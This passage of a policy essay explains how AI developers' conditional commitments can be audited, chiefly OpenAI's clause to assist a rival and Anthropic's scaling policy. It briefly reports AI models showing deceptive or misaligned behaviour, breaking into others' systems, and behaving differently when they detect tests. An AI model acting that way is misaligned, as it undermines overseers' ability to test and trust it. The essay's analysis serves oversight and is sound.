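# Specifying Triggers and Adjudicators for AI Developers' Conditional Commitments

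## The parts of a conditional commitment

A conditional commitment is a promise to act in a stated way if a stated condition is met. Loan contracts and arms treaties often contain them, and since 2018 developers of advanced AI systems have made some too. People who work on AI policy often call these if-then commitments. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. Neither company gave an outsider the power to decide whether its condition had been met.

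### Six parts, shown on a loan

Suppose a bank lends to a bakery and worries that the owner will take too much money out of the business if sales fall. The loan contract therefore includes a covenant, a promise in addition to repayment that the borrower must keep until the loan ends. A complete covenant has six parts.

- The trigger is the condition that makes the promised action due. Here it is the bakery's cash falling below three months of rent and wages.
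- The promised action is what the owner must then do: take no money out of the business until the cash has stayed above that line for two quarters. Without an end point he could stop for a day and start again.
- The evidence is whatever counts as showing that the trigger has come about, in this case the bank statement for the last day of each quarter. For less tidy evidence the contract also needs a standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be and which side has to make its case.
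- The adjudicator is the person or body whose finding settles the question. The bank and the bakery have agreed on an accountant. If the owner did the job himself, the arrangement would be self-assessment.
- The deadline is the date by which the accountant must report, ten days after the quarter ends.
- The default is what happens if nobody decides, or the evidence is missing, by the deadline. If no report arrives, withdrawals stop anyway.

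A conditional commitment needs more than a trigger and an action. If a loan covenant has no default for a missing statement, the owner can avoid a breach by never sending one. If the accountant has no deadline, the review can continue while money leaves the business. Even a covenant with all these parts can be evaded. The owner could borrow from a cousin on 30 June, show a healthy balance, and repay the cousin on 2 July. To prevent this, a careful bank would ask for the average balance over the quarter.

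### Why anyone promises in advance

The owner signs gladly because the bad quarter is still hypothetical. When it comes, he will have reasons to break his promise, since he has a mortgage of his own and expects trade to pick up in the spring. The bank wants the promise early because it expects him to find those reasons persuasive. An AI developer is in much the same position as the owner. A model capable enough to be dangerous is probably also the most valuable product the company has ever had, and its rivals may be only months behind, so the company has the most to lose from pausing just when its commitment requires it to pause.

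*Planning for AGI and beyond* lists OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the measures meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

The main early account of the idea in AI, Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), gives other reasons for it. Karnofsky wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, after working on the first proposals in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers had used the term "if-then commitments" in the journal *Science* earlier in 2024. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is the president of Anthropic and that through her he had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

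The general form in Karnofsky's paper is that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place. In the example he develops at length, X, which he calls a tripwire capability, is the ability to advise a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. In his notes, he describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, no relevant expertise, and a better than 10 percent chance of success with the model's help. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even store it.

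Karnofsky's case for the conditional form is partly political. Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who expects it never can sign the same promise, since the second person expects it to require little more than some testing. Companies can also use the promise to plan which safeguards to staff and build before they need them, and regulators get a template that somebody has already tried. These benefits don't depend on a company distrusting its future decisions. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and he wanted regulation to take over. His follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposes six capabilities that might deserve such promises.

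Karnofsky later took up the self-binding argument, mostly to argue against it. By then he had led a rewrite of Anthropic's policy as an employee there. His February 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies to people who had understood the old policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", after Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that the Sirens could not lure him. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for that impression and that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. But he argues that the field changes fast, so a rigid promise can tie a company to measures that do little for safety, and that staff who find a measure unreasonable will satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose. This is a good reason to keep the promised action flexible, but much less clearly a reason for the company to do the judging itself.

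The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* offers a rough check on what happens when nobody commits in advance. It lists commitments a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and argues that models have since met or nearly met every condition while development has continued. The exercise is weakened because the author chose the conditions knowing what had happened. It does illustrate how easily a condition that once sounded alarming becomes ordinary when nobody has named it as a trigger beforehand.

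### Where AI developers have made such promises

The earliest prominent example is OpenAI's promise in its 2018 Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project close to AGI. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI's April 2026 principles do not include that promise.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy followed on 19 September 2023 and was the first policy of its kind from any company, as the AI governance research centre GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2023) built the policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each ASL sets out the safeguards required for models at a given level of capability. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2 and committed to pause before they outgrew its safeguards. The policy contains all six parts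 in some form.

| Part | Anthropic's policy of September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model nears the next level. For ASL-3, it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or it succeeds on half of a set of tasks that test autonomy |
| Promised action | Pause training until the next level's containment measures are in place |
| Evidence | Tests for dangerous capabilities, which Anthropic set to trip somewhat below the level of real concern |
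| Adjudicator | Anthropic itself; the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the results |
| Deadline | Tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods), and every three months |
| Default | If a test trips and the safeguards are not ready, training stops while Anthropic analyses the risk |

The default was the strongest part, because it stopped the training run in cases of uncertainty. But the company itself then did the analysis. If Anthropic concluded that its test had been overly conservative and that the model was not close to the next level, it could write new tests, amend the policy with its board's approval and continue training. The policy also had no default for a late test. Anthropic (2026) reports on its page of policy updates that in October 2024 it found it had finished its latest round of testing three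 days after the three-month mark. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes testing worse. That may well be right, and three days matter little, but a deadline constrains a company less if the company can extend it after missing it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. In the early version that Karnofsky describes, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four risk categories. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" but planned to choose safeguards case by case, so its framework had a trigger without a fixed action.

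In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, accepted a common conditional commitment at a summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable and, in the extreme, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below them. The commitments are voluntary, and more companies had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government.

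Some of this has since become law. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act's code of practice among the rules that have begun to require published frameworks. Anthropic has meanwhile loosened its own promise. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, still contains a table of capability thresholds, but it separates what Anthropic plans to do at each one regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry and cannot commit to doing alone. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. GovAI thought it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep promises that a company will not follow, but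 worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse.

Companies also pause without having promised to. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*). Six weeks is significant in a market where, by Amodei's account, a few months often separate the leading American companies. But the delay was not tied to a trigger, so outsiders had no grounds to demand it and would have no clause to cite if the company shortened it.

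### The room to say "not yet"

Suppose the bank had settled for looser wording: the owner takes nothing out "if the bakery gets into serious difficulty". If the accountant still judges, the wording would cause arguments, and she might call it too early or too late, but she gains nothing from either mistake. Now suppose the covenant keeps its cash figure and the owner judges. He could misreport the balance, but that would be dishonest, and a single bank statement would expose him. If the wording is loose and the owner also judges, he no longer has to lie. He can argue that a large order may be on its way, or that the difficulty is not yet "serious", and do so every quarter until the money is gone. Experiments on self-serving judgement suggest that he would believe his own argument.

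Triggers about AI tend to be loose because capability rises gradually, with no natural point at which it becomes dangerous. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* compares the problem to everyday questions such as "How many hot days make a heatwave?" Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported did not settle the question, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before the results are ready.

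A developer that judges its own commitments can declare a trigger met even when the trigger is ambiguous. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But by Anthropic's own account, these safeguards were feasible and came at a reasonable cost. For the higher levels, Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with much the same effect. Anthropic changed the policy before those triggers could be met. It gave several reasons, including the ambiguity of the triggers and a political climate hostile to regulation, and one company's history can't show how much these reasons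 mattered compared with the cost.

### What the parties can see and what a stranger can check

A more precise trigger helps only if someone other than the promisor can tell when it has occurred. In work that began in the 1980s, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of incomplete contracts, which leave some future situations uncovered. One reason for these gaps is that the parties can often observe something they cannot verify, meaning prove to an outsider such as a court. The bank's manager buys his bread at the bakery, so he and the owner both know that the queue has gone and the best baker has left. But no judge could rule on "the life has gone out of the place", so the lawyer puts the cash balance in the covenant instead. It is a cruder sign of trouble, but an outsider can check it.

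When a contract doesn't cover a situation, or depends on something nobody can prove, whoever controls the asset decides what to do. Grossman and Hart called this the residual right of control. An AI developer controls its models, computers and test results. If only its own staff can recognise the trigger, the developer has in practice promised to decide later.

AI developers' promises often fail even the weaker test. The bank manager can at least see the queue, but a government or rival company usually cannot see a developer's unpublished test results, so the trigger may occur without anyone outside knowing. Other conditions, such as whether a competing project is "safety-conscious", are visible enough but still hard to prove. With the biological tests at Anthropic, even the people best placed to know did not know the answer.

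The Seoul text addresses the problem in one sentence: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The UK and Republic of Korea governments did not specify who should be able to make that assessment, and the signatories promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. Anthropic now writes that it is probably best for third parties to judge whether a developer's case for safety is adequate, and its policy provides for outside reviewers of its risk reports in some circumstances. Reviewers with good access can observe much of what the staff observe. But many of the current thresholds require "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, and Anthropic concedes that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Two honest reviewers could therefore read the same file and disagree, and the developer could choose to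 rely on the one who concludes that the threshold has not yet been crossed.

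## Finding the loopholes in a clause: OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival takes up two sentences of its 2018 Charter, under the heading "Long-term safety". The reason OpenAI gave was that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", but says the promise might take effect, for example, when the rival has a better than even chance of succeeding within two years.

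### How to audit a clause

An auditor here is anyone who wants to know how much a promise binds a company, such as a regulator, a journalist or one of the company's employees. The method assumes that whoever applies the clause will not lie but would much prefer to conclude that its conditions have not been met.

1. Copy out the exact words and sort them into the six parts (trigger, action, evidence, adjudicator, deadline, default), leaving a blank where the text has nothing.
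2. Split the trigger into the separate questions that somebody has to answer yes or no.
3. Name what makes each question loose.
4. Write the most reasonable sentence with which an interested reader could answer no. If only a lie would do, the wording is tight.
5. Estimate how often all the answers would come out yes together.
6. Try the clause on a real case, and find out who can rewrite it.

Most of the loose wording an auditor finds is of four kinds. The first is a value judgment, on which people can disagree even when they agree on every fact. The second is a vague word such as "close", which covers a range with no clear limit. The third is a forecast, which nobody can check on the day the promise should take effect. The fourth is an example in place of a rule, which shows what the drafter had in mind but doesn't require anything.

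The assist clause specifies only two of the six parts, a trigger and an action. It names no evidence, adjudicator, deadline or default, so OpenAI itself is the judge. The action is also vague. "Stop competing" could mean ending training runs, taking ChatGPT off the market or merely not hurrying, and "assisting" could mean lending staff, computers or advice. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI could call that assistance, but the clause also requires it to stop competing, which it did not do with either company.

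### The wording, phrase by phrase

"Value-aligned" requires a value judgment, but OpenAI did not specify whose values count. The nearest standard in the Charter is OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Every developer would claim to share that aim, and a reader with a stake in the outcome can always doubt the claim. OpenAI (2025) expressed a similar doubt in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, writing that it faced "intense competition from for-profit companies who are focused on private gain". OpenAI named no company, but its description would disqualify nearly every rival with enough money to build AGI.

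More facts would not settle the matter. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, recounts that in February Anthropic refused to give the US government unfettered access to its AI for military use. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War. Two readers who agree on these events will still judge Anthropic differently if one sees a company that gave up money for its values and the other sees a company that set its values above those of an elected government.

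"Safety-conscious" is a value judgment that can be read loosely or strictly. On the loose reading, a developer qualifies if it takes safety seriously enough to publish a policy and employ people to carry it out, which every leading company does. On the strict reading, it must actually keep its models under control, and perhaps no company does. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's change of corporate structure, notes that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have broken into other organisations' systems. Someone at OpenAI with a stake in the outcome could apply the strict reading to Anthropic and cite this as evidence. They would not have to apply the same reading to OpenAI, because the clause covers only the rival's attitude to safety. Whether the rival is safer than OpenAI therefore has no bearing on whether it qualifies.

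The clause leaves unclear what counts as a "project". The word suits a research group with a single aim, which is roughly what OpenAI was in 2018, but it may not cover a company with customers and a range of products, a government programme, or a partnership of several firms. The clause also refers to only one project. If two rivals are close to AGI at the same time, it gives no way to choose between them, and OpenAI could argue that helping one would only intensify the race with the other.

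"Comes close" is vague, partly because AGI is itself vague. OpenAI's definition of AGI depends on "most" economically valuable work, so a reader who wants more time can ask for one more kind of work, such as plumbing or running a company for a year. The reader can also cite OpenAI's statements on related subjects. In September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI wrote that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A company could build AGI without RSI, but the statement would sound like an answer to whether AGI is close.

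"Before we do" compares two forecasts, one of which rests on OpenAI's unpublished results. The phrase is also ambiguous. If it modifies "comes close", the rival only has to get close first, even if OpenAI catches up a month later. If it modifies "building AGI", the rival has to be likely to finish first. In that case OpenAI could escape the promise by speeding up, which the promise was supposed to prevent. Outsiders have no agreed way to tell who is ahead. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, from October 2026, notes that none of the four companies has defined in a filing what "winning" would mean.

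The phrase "case-by-case agreements" postpones the promise to a later negotiation. Lawyers call this an agreement to agree, and courts are often reluctant to enforce one. The rival also has to consent, and it may not want a competitor's help or may dislike the terms. OpenAI set no date for starting or finishing talks, so it could truthfully report for years that discussions were under way. Leaving the terms open was sensible, since in 2018 nobody could know who the rival would be or what help it would need, but OpenAI could still have named a judge.

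OpenAI gave an example instead of a rule when it wrote "a typical triggering condition might be". Suppose the bakery's loan contract had said that a typical sign of trouble might be cash below three months of rent and wages. An owner with two months of cash could reply that his case wasn't typical because a big customer was about to pay. OpenAI could also say its case wasn't typical, and the word "might" gives it a second reply. The example is still useful because it shows that in 2018 OpenAI was thinking of a moment up to two years before AGI, at roughly even odds. Anyone who claimed that "close" meant a few weeks away would have to explain why the only numbers in the clause suggest a longer period.

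A "better-than-even chance" is a forecast, and the Charter does not name a forecaster. A reader with a stake in the answer could put the chance at 45 percent, and no later event would prove that estimate wrong, even if the rival built AGI eighteen months later. People can check a forecaster's record over many predictions, but nobody gets many chances to predict the arrival of AGI. "Success" is also ambiguous. It could mean building AGI or building it safely, which is less likely.

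The remaining phrase, "in the next two years", is the tightest in the clause because the length of the period is clear, but the period has no fixed start. It runs from whenever someone makes the forecast, and nobody has to make one. A developer that announces every January that AGI is probably three years away never reaches the trigger.

### Five likely answers and an unlikely trigger

Suppose that a rival really has reached the position that OpenAI had in mind in 2018. Someone at OpenAI has to answer five questions. Is the rival value-aligned? Is it safety-conscious? Does it count as a project? Is it close to AGI? Will it get there before OpenAI? Give each question a 0.8 chance of a yes. The figure is invented for illustration, but it is generous, given how easy the denials are. If the answers are independent, meaning that one tells you nothing about the others, the chance of five yeses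 is 0.8 to the fifth power:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So the trigger counts as met about a third of the time, although each question alone would probably get a yes. For the whole clause to have a 0.8 chance of being met, each question would need about a 0.96 chance of a yes. Someone who wants the trigger to fail has the easier task, because a single no is enough.

Repeated reviews would raise the chance of finding the trigger met. If four independent reviews each had a 0.33 chance of finding it met, the chance that at least one would is about 0.8. But the Charter does not require any review, and the same staff would probably give the same answers each time.

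The answers are unlikely to be independent in practice. In the table, each question always has a 0.8 chance of a yes, and only the correlation between answers changes.

| How the five answers go together | Chance of five yeses |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.33 |
| The judge is fair in four cases out of five (each yes has a 0.95 chance) and reluctant in the fifth (0.2) | 0.62 |
| All five are always the same | 0.80 |
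| No two questions ever get a no in the same case | 0 |

The zero arises when the noes never overlap. Each of the five questions gets a no in a fifth of cases, so together the noes cover every case, and no case gets five yeses. A real clause won't be quite that extreme, but the assist clause leans that way because the qualities it asks for tend to conflict. A developer that spends more time on safety will often be slower, so the rivals most likely to count as safety-conscious are less likely to be ahead.

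Answers can also be correlated because one judge gives all of them and his wishes affect each one. In the second row of the table, the overall chance rises to 0.62, but most of that comes from cases in which the judge is fair. When he is reluctant, the chance of five yeses is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 3 in 10,000. Those are likely to be the cases in which AGI really is close and the company would lose most by stepping aside.

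The same numbers help in deciding whether to change the wording or the judge. Removing all doubt from one of the five questions would raise the reluctant judge's chance of finding the trigger met to only 0.16%. With a fair judge and the original wording, the chance would be 77%. Tighter wording helps more when it leaves a reluctant judge nothing to interpret, and a later section tries to draft such a clause.

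### Does the clause already apply?

The obvious real case to test is Anthropic in 2026. The argument that OpenAI's promise has fallen due needs four premises:

1. AGI is more likely than not within two years, to judge by what the heads of the leading companies say.
2. Anthropic is on course to get there before OpenAI.
3. Anthropic is value-aligned and safety-conscious.
4. OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise.

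If all four hold, OpenAI should stop competing with Anthropic and start helping it.

Some of the evidence that AGI is near comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?*, he said at an event in New Delhi earlier in 2026 that "AGI feels pretty close at this point" and that superintelligence was "a few years away". Superintelligence would go beyond AGI, so his view implies that AGI should arrive sooner. IBTimes Australia notes that Anthropic's published timeline puts recursive self-improvement in early 2027.

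Altman's phrase "feels pretty close" isn't a probability, and he was not talking about Anthropic. Executives who are raising money also have a reason to make AGI sound near, though OpenAI could hardly offer that as its defence. His remark is poor evidence that the odds are better than even, but much better evidence against any future claim by OpenAI that AGI is remote. An auditor should keep a file of what a company tells investors and audiences about its progress, because those statements can rule out a later denial.

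The premise that Anthropic will be first is the weakest of the four, and it would probably fail on the second meaning of "before we do". Desmarais reports that by April 2026 investors valued Anthropic at 800 billion dollars, on a par with OpenAI. But that valuation reflects expected profits, and a company can earn more than its rivals without being closer to AGI. OpenAI can also reply that its best models are unreleased, which an outsider cannot check.

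The case that Anthropic is safety-conscious is fairly good. In September 2026 Amodei, its chief executive, published an essay arguing that developers should improve their models more slowly. He asked for outside evaluators with employee-like access, which Altman called "a great idea" and promised to provide at OpenAI too. After that it would be awkward for OpenAI to describe Anthropic as careless. But OpenAI could reply that Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in February 2026 and, as IBTimes Australia points out, released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, less than four weeks after the essay. Whether the release makes Anthropic less safety-conscious depends on whether a small, cheap model counts as an advance at the frontier.

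OpenAI does not seem to have publicly answered this argument or explained why it has not applied the clause. The nearest it has come is *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, which does not mention the promise. The company wrote there that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they work together on common standards. It wanted many companies to succeed rather than one winning. Under the standards it proposed, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. Cautious developers would then not be at a disadvantage to reckless ones, and nobody would need to step aside to end the race.

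That is a reasonable argument for repealing the promise, but it doesn't show that the condition hasn't been met. If OpenAI applied the clause according to its purpose, much would depend on whether such standards exist. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Under the Charter, the mission is likewise fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to achieve it. Someone who takes those words seriously could accept shared standards as a substitute for stepping aside once developers had adopted them, but at the end of November 2026 the standards were only a proposal. In the same statement, OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs worked to comparable standards, a situation close to the race it described in 2018.

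Competition authorities might also try to block OpenAI from assisting a rival. Critics called the informal September agreement among the heads of the leading companies a cartel, and that charge would be much stronger if one of the two largest developers left the market and helped the other. OpenAI could cite this as a reason for delay, and the clause has no default that would apply in the meantime.

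### From the Charter to the principles of 2026

Whether the promise still stands depends on which document one reads. Before October 2025 the Charter had some contractual force. Not For Private Gain quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier for-profit company, which said that the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure without mentioning the Charter or the assist clause. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had a say over OpenAI's controlling nonprofit because they supervise charities, negotiated changes to the plan.

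Delaware and California settled with OpenAI in October 2025, and their terms on the Charter differ. OpenAI's new for-profit arm is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company with a public purpose written into its founding documents. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the PBC will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC will publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as containing the principles the PBC "will use". Delaware's version is more useful to anybody who wants OpenAI to act on the clause, because publishing a promise is a smaller duty than keeping it.

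The California memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address and attaches no copy. OpenAI controls that web page, so if it edited the page, it could argue that its duty covered the new text. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, including changes to the "PBC Delaware charter", but that phrase refers to the PBC's certificate of incorporation. Nothing on the list covers edits to the OpenAI Charter. Delaware requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", and somebody would have to decide whether dropping the assist clause was one.

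Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the return of the Charter and quoted a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called it "one of the key concessions that we got". The coalition also pointed out that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. The attorneys general have other ways to enforce the promise. Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. California would have a simple case if OpenAI took the Charter down, but if OpenAI left it up and ignored a qualifying rival, a judge would have to decide what "value-aligned" means without further guidance.

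Another provision might strengthen the clause by requiring the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on "safety and security issues". The assist clause appears under the heading "Long-term safety", so one can fairly argue that stepping aside for a rival is such an issue. Not For Private Gain observes that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security issues". If OpenAI treats the decision to assist a rival as a commercial one, the directors may weigh the shareholders' losses, which would be enormous.

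On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles*, in which Altman (2026) listed five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to assist a rival is not among them. In the closest passage, Altman expected that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This commits the company to nothing specific, since Altman was predicting a need, and OpenAI would decide when it had arisen. He also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not mention the assist clause or explain whether the new list replaced the Charter.

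In June OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that its work "is guided by five core principles", meaning the April list. The Charter was still on its website late that month, with the clause intact. OpenAI can therefore point to the Charter if asked whether it has kept its agreement with California, and to the April list if asked what it will do about Anthropic. The October 2025 agreements count against the second answer, because they name the Charter and predate the list by six months, but they do not oblige OpenAI to explain how the Charter and the list fit together.

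OpenAI had a good opportunity to clarify the promise in its PBC's first public report on its mission, which was due around the end of October 2026. The PBC must publish such a report at least once a year. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in the report that it still stood by the assist promise and to describe what it had done to prepare for it. By the end of November, there was no sign of a public answer.

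OpenAI also appears never to have named anyone to decide whether a rival meets the condition. It has turned to outsiders for other judgments. For a time, its contract with Microsoft assigned an expert panel to verify any claim to have reached AGI. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Those assessments concern OpenAI's own systems, and judging a rival's progress would require access to the rival. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt OpenAI's releases, likewise oversees what OpenAI itself builds and deploys.

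With no one else to decide, the question would presumably go to the boards. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has a duty to the mission and can remove the PBC's directors, so in principle it could insist that the company step aside. But according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from November 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, all except Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sit on the PBC's board. Those nine would have to decide whether a company they direct should stop competing with its main rival.

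## Choosing what the condition measures

Those nine directors would have an easier job if OpenAI had tied its promise to something they could look up. A drafter can choose from five main kinds of condition, and many clauses combine them.

| Kind of condition | How someone measures it | How the promisor can game it | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dated event, such as a rival's release of a model | Look it up in the public record | Delay the event, or call it something else | The event becomes routine |
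| A capability shown in a test | Run the model on a fixed set of tasks | Test half-heartedly, or choose convenient tasks | Every new model passes |
| A proxy, such as training compute | Read a number off a log or a bill | Reach the same capability by a route the number leaves out | The link between the number and the danger changes |
| A forecast | Ask people for probabilities and combine the answers | Choose the forecasters, the question or the rule for combining | Each new model can overturn it |
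| A broad standard applied by a judge | Put the evidence to the judge | Choose the judge, or hold evidence back | Slowly, since the judge can apply it to new facts |

A calendar date is the easiest condition to check, but it doesn't depend on what a model can do. It suits duties that should recur, such as testing. Other events, such as a model's release, are more closely tied to the danger. A developer might promise to have certain safeguards in place before it releases a model, and anyone can see a release. But the developer can use the model internally for months beforehand, or give it to a few hundred customers and call that a preview rather than a release.

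A test measures capability more directly. Anthropic's 2023 policy set one trigger at success on half of a set of autonomy tasks. A pass is better evidence than a failure, because a model that fails a task may be able to do it with more time, better tools or clearer instructions. A developer that would rather not find the capability also has a reason to try less hard, so the drafter should specify the hours, the tools and who runs the test along with the score. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects them to get better at detecting tests, according to Free Press Journal.

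Tests also become less useful as models improve. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that Pachocki thinks models had largely saturated the existing benchmarks by the time GPT-4 arrived in 2023. Once most models score near the top, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from one that is only slightly better. Every new model would then meet a trigger tied to that test, and if the developer retired the test, no model could meet it.

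### Training compute in the EU AI Act

The best-known proxy in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, a general-purpose model counts as carrying "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard is broad and awkward to apply, so the same article presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

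The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will cross it. Early notice is feasible because companies book computing capacity long before a training run ends. The provider may then argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The provider must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also give a model below the line the same classification, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

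A company therefore gains little by saying nothing, because the duties follow from the compute figure unless the Commission decides otherwise. Under OpenAI's assist clause, by contrast, nothing happens unless OpenAI finds that the trigger has been met. The Commission does depend on providers for the compute figure, since nobody outside a company has its training logs, but it can demand documents and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

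Developers could try to stay under the compute threshold by, for example, training a small model on text written by a large one, so that much of the computation happens outside the small model's training run. The Act's recitals address this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. They do not count the compute a finished model uses while it works on an answer, although developers have made models much more capable since 2024 by letting them reason for longer.

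The number also ages in two directions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, so the line was already catching models well behind the leaders. Meanwhile training methods improve. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace has continued, a result that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 would have needed an eighth as much two years later:

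10^25 ÷ 2^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10^24

A capable model could fall well below a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, probably took about a third of that to train, yet it competed with leading models trained with more compute.

### How the pandemic bonds failed

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how precise conditions can miss what they are meant to detect, even when nobody cheats and an outsider does the counting. After money was slow to reach the countries affected by the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the Bank set up a fund to pay poor countries early in an outbreak. In June 2017 it raised 320 million dollars by selling bonds that ran until July 2020, and it arranged another 105 million dollars of cover through swaps, a similar kind of insurance. Investors received high interest but stood to lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met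 certain numerical conditions. A modelling firm, AIR Worldwide, did the calculations.

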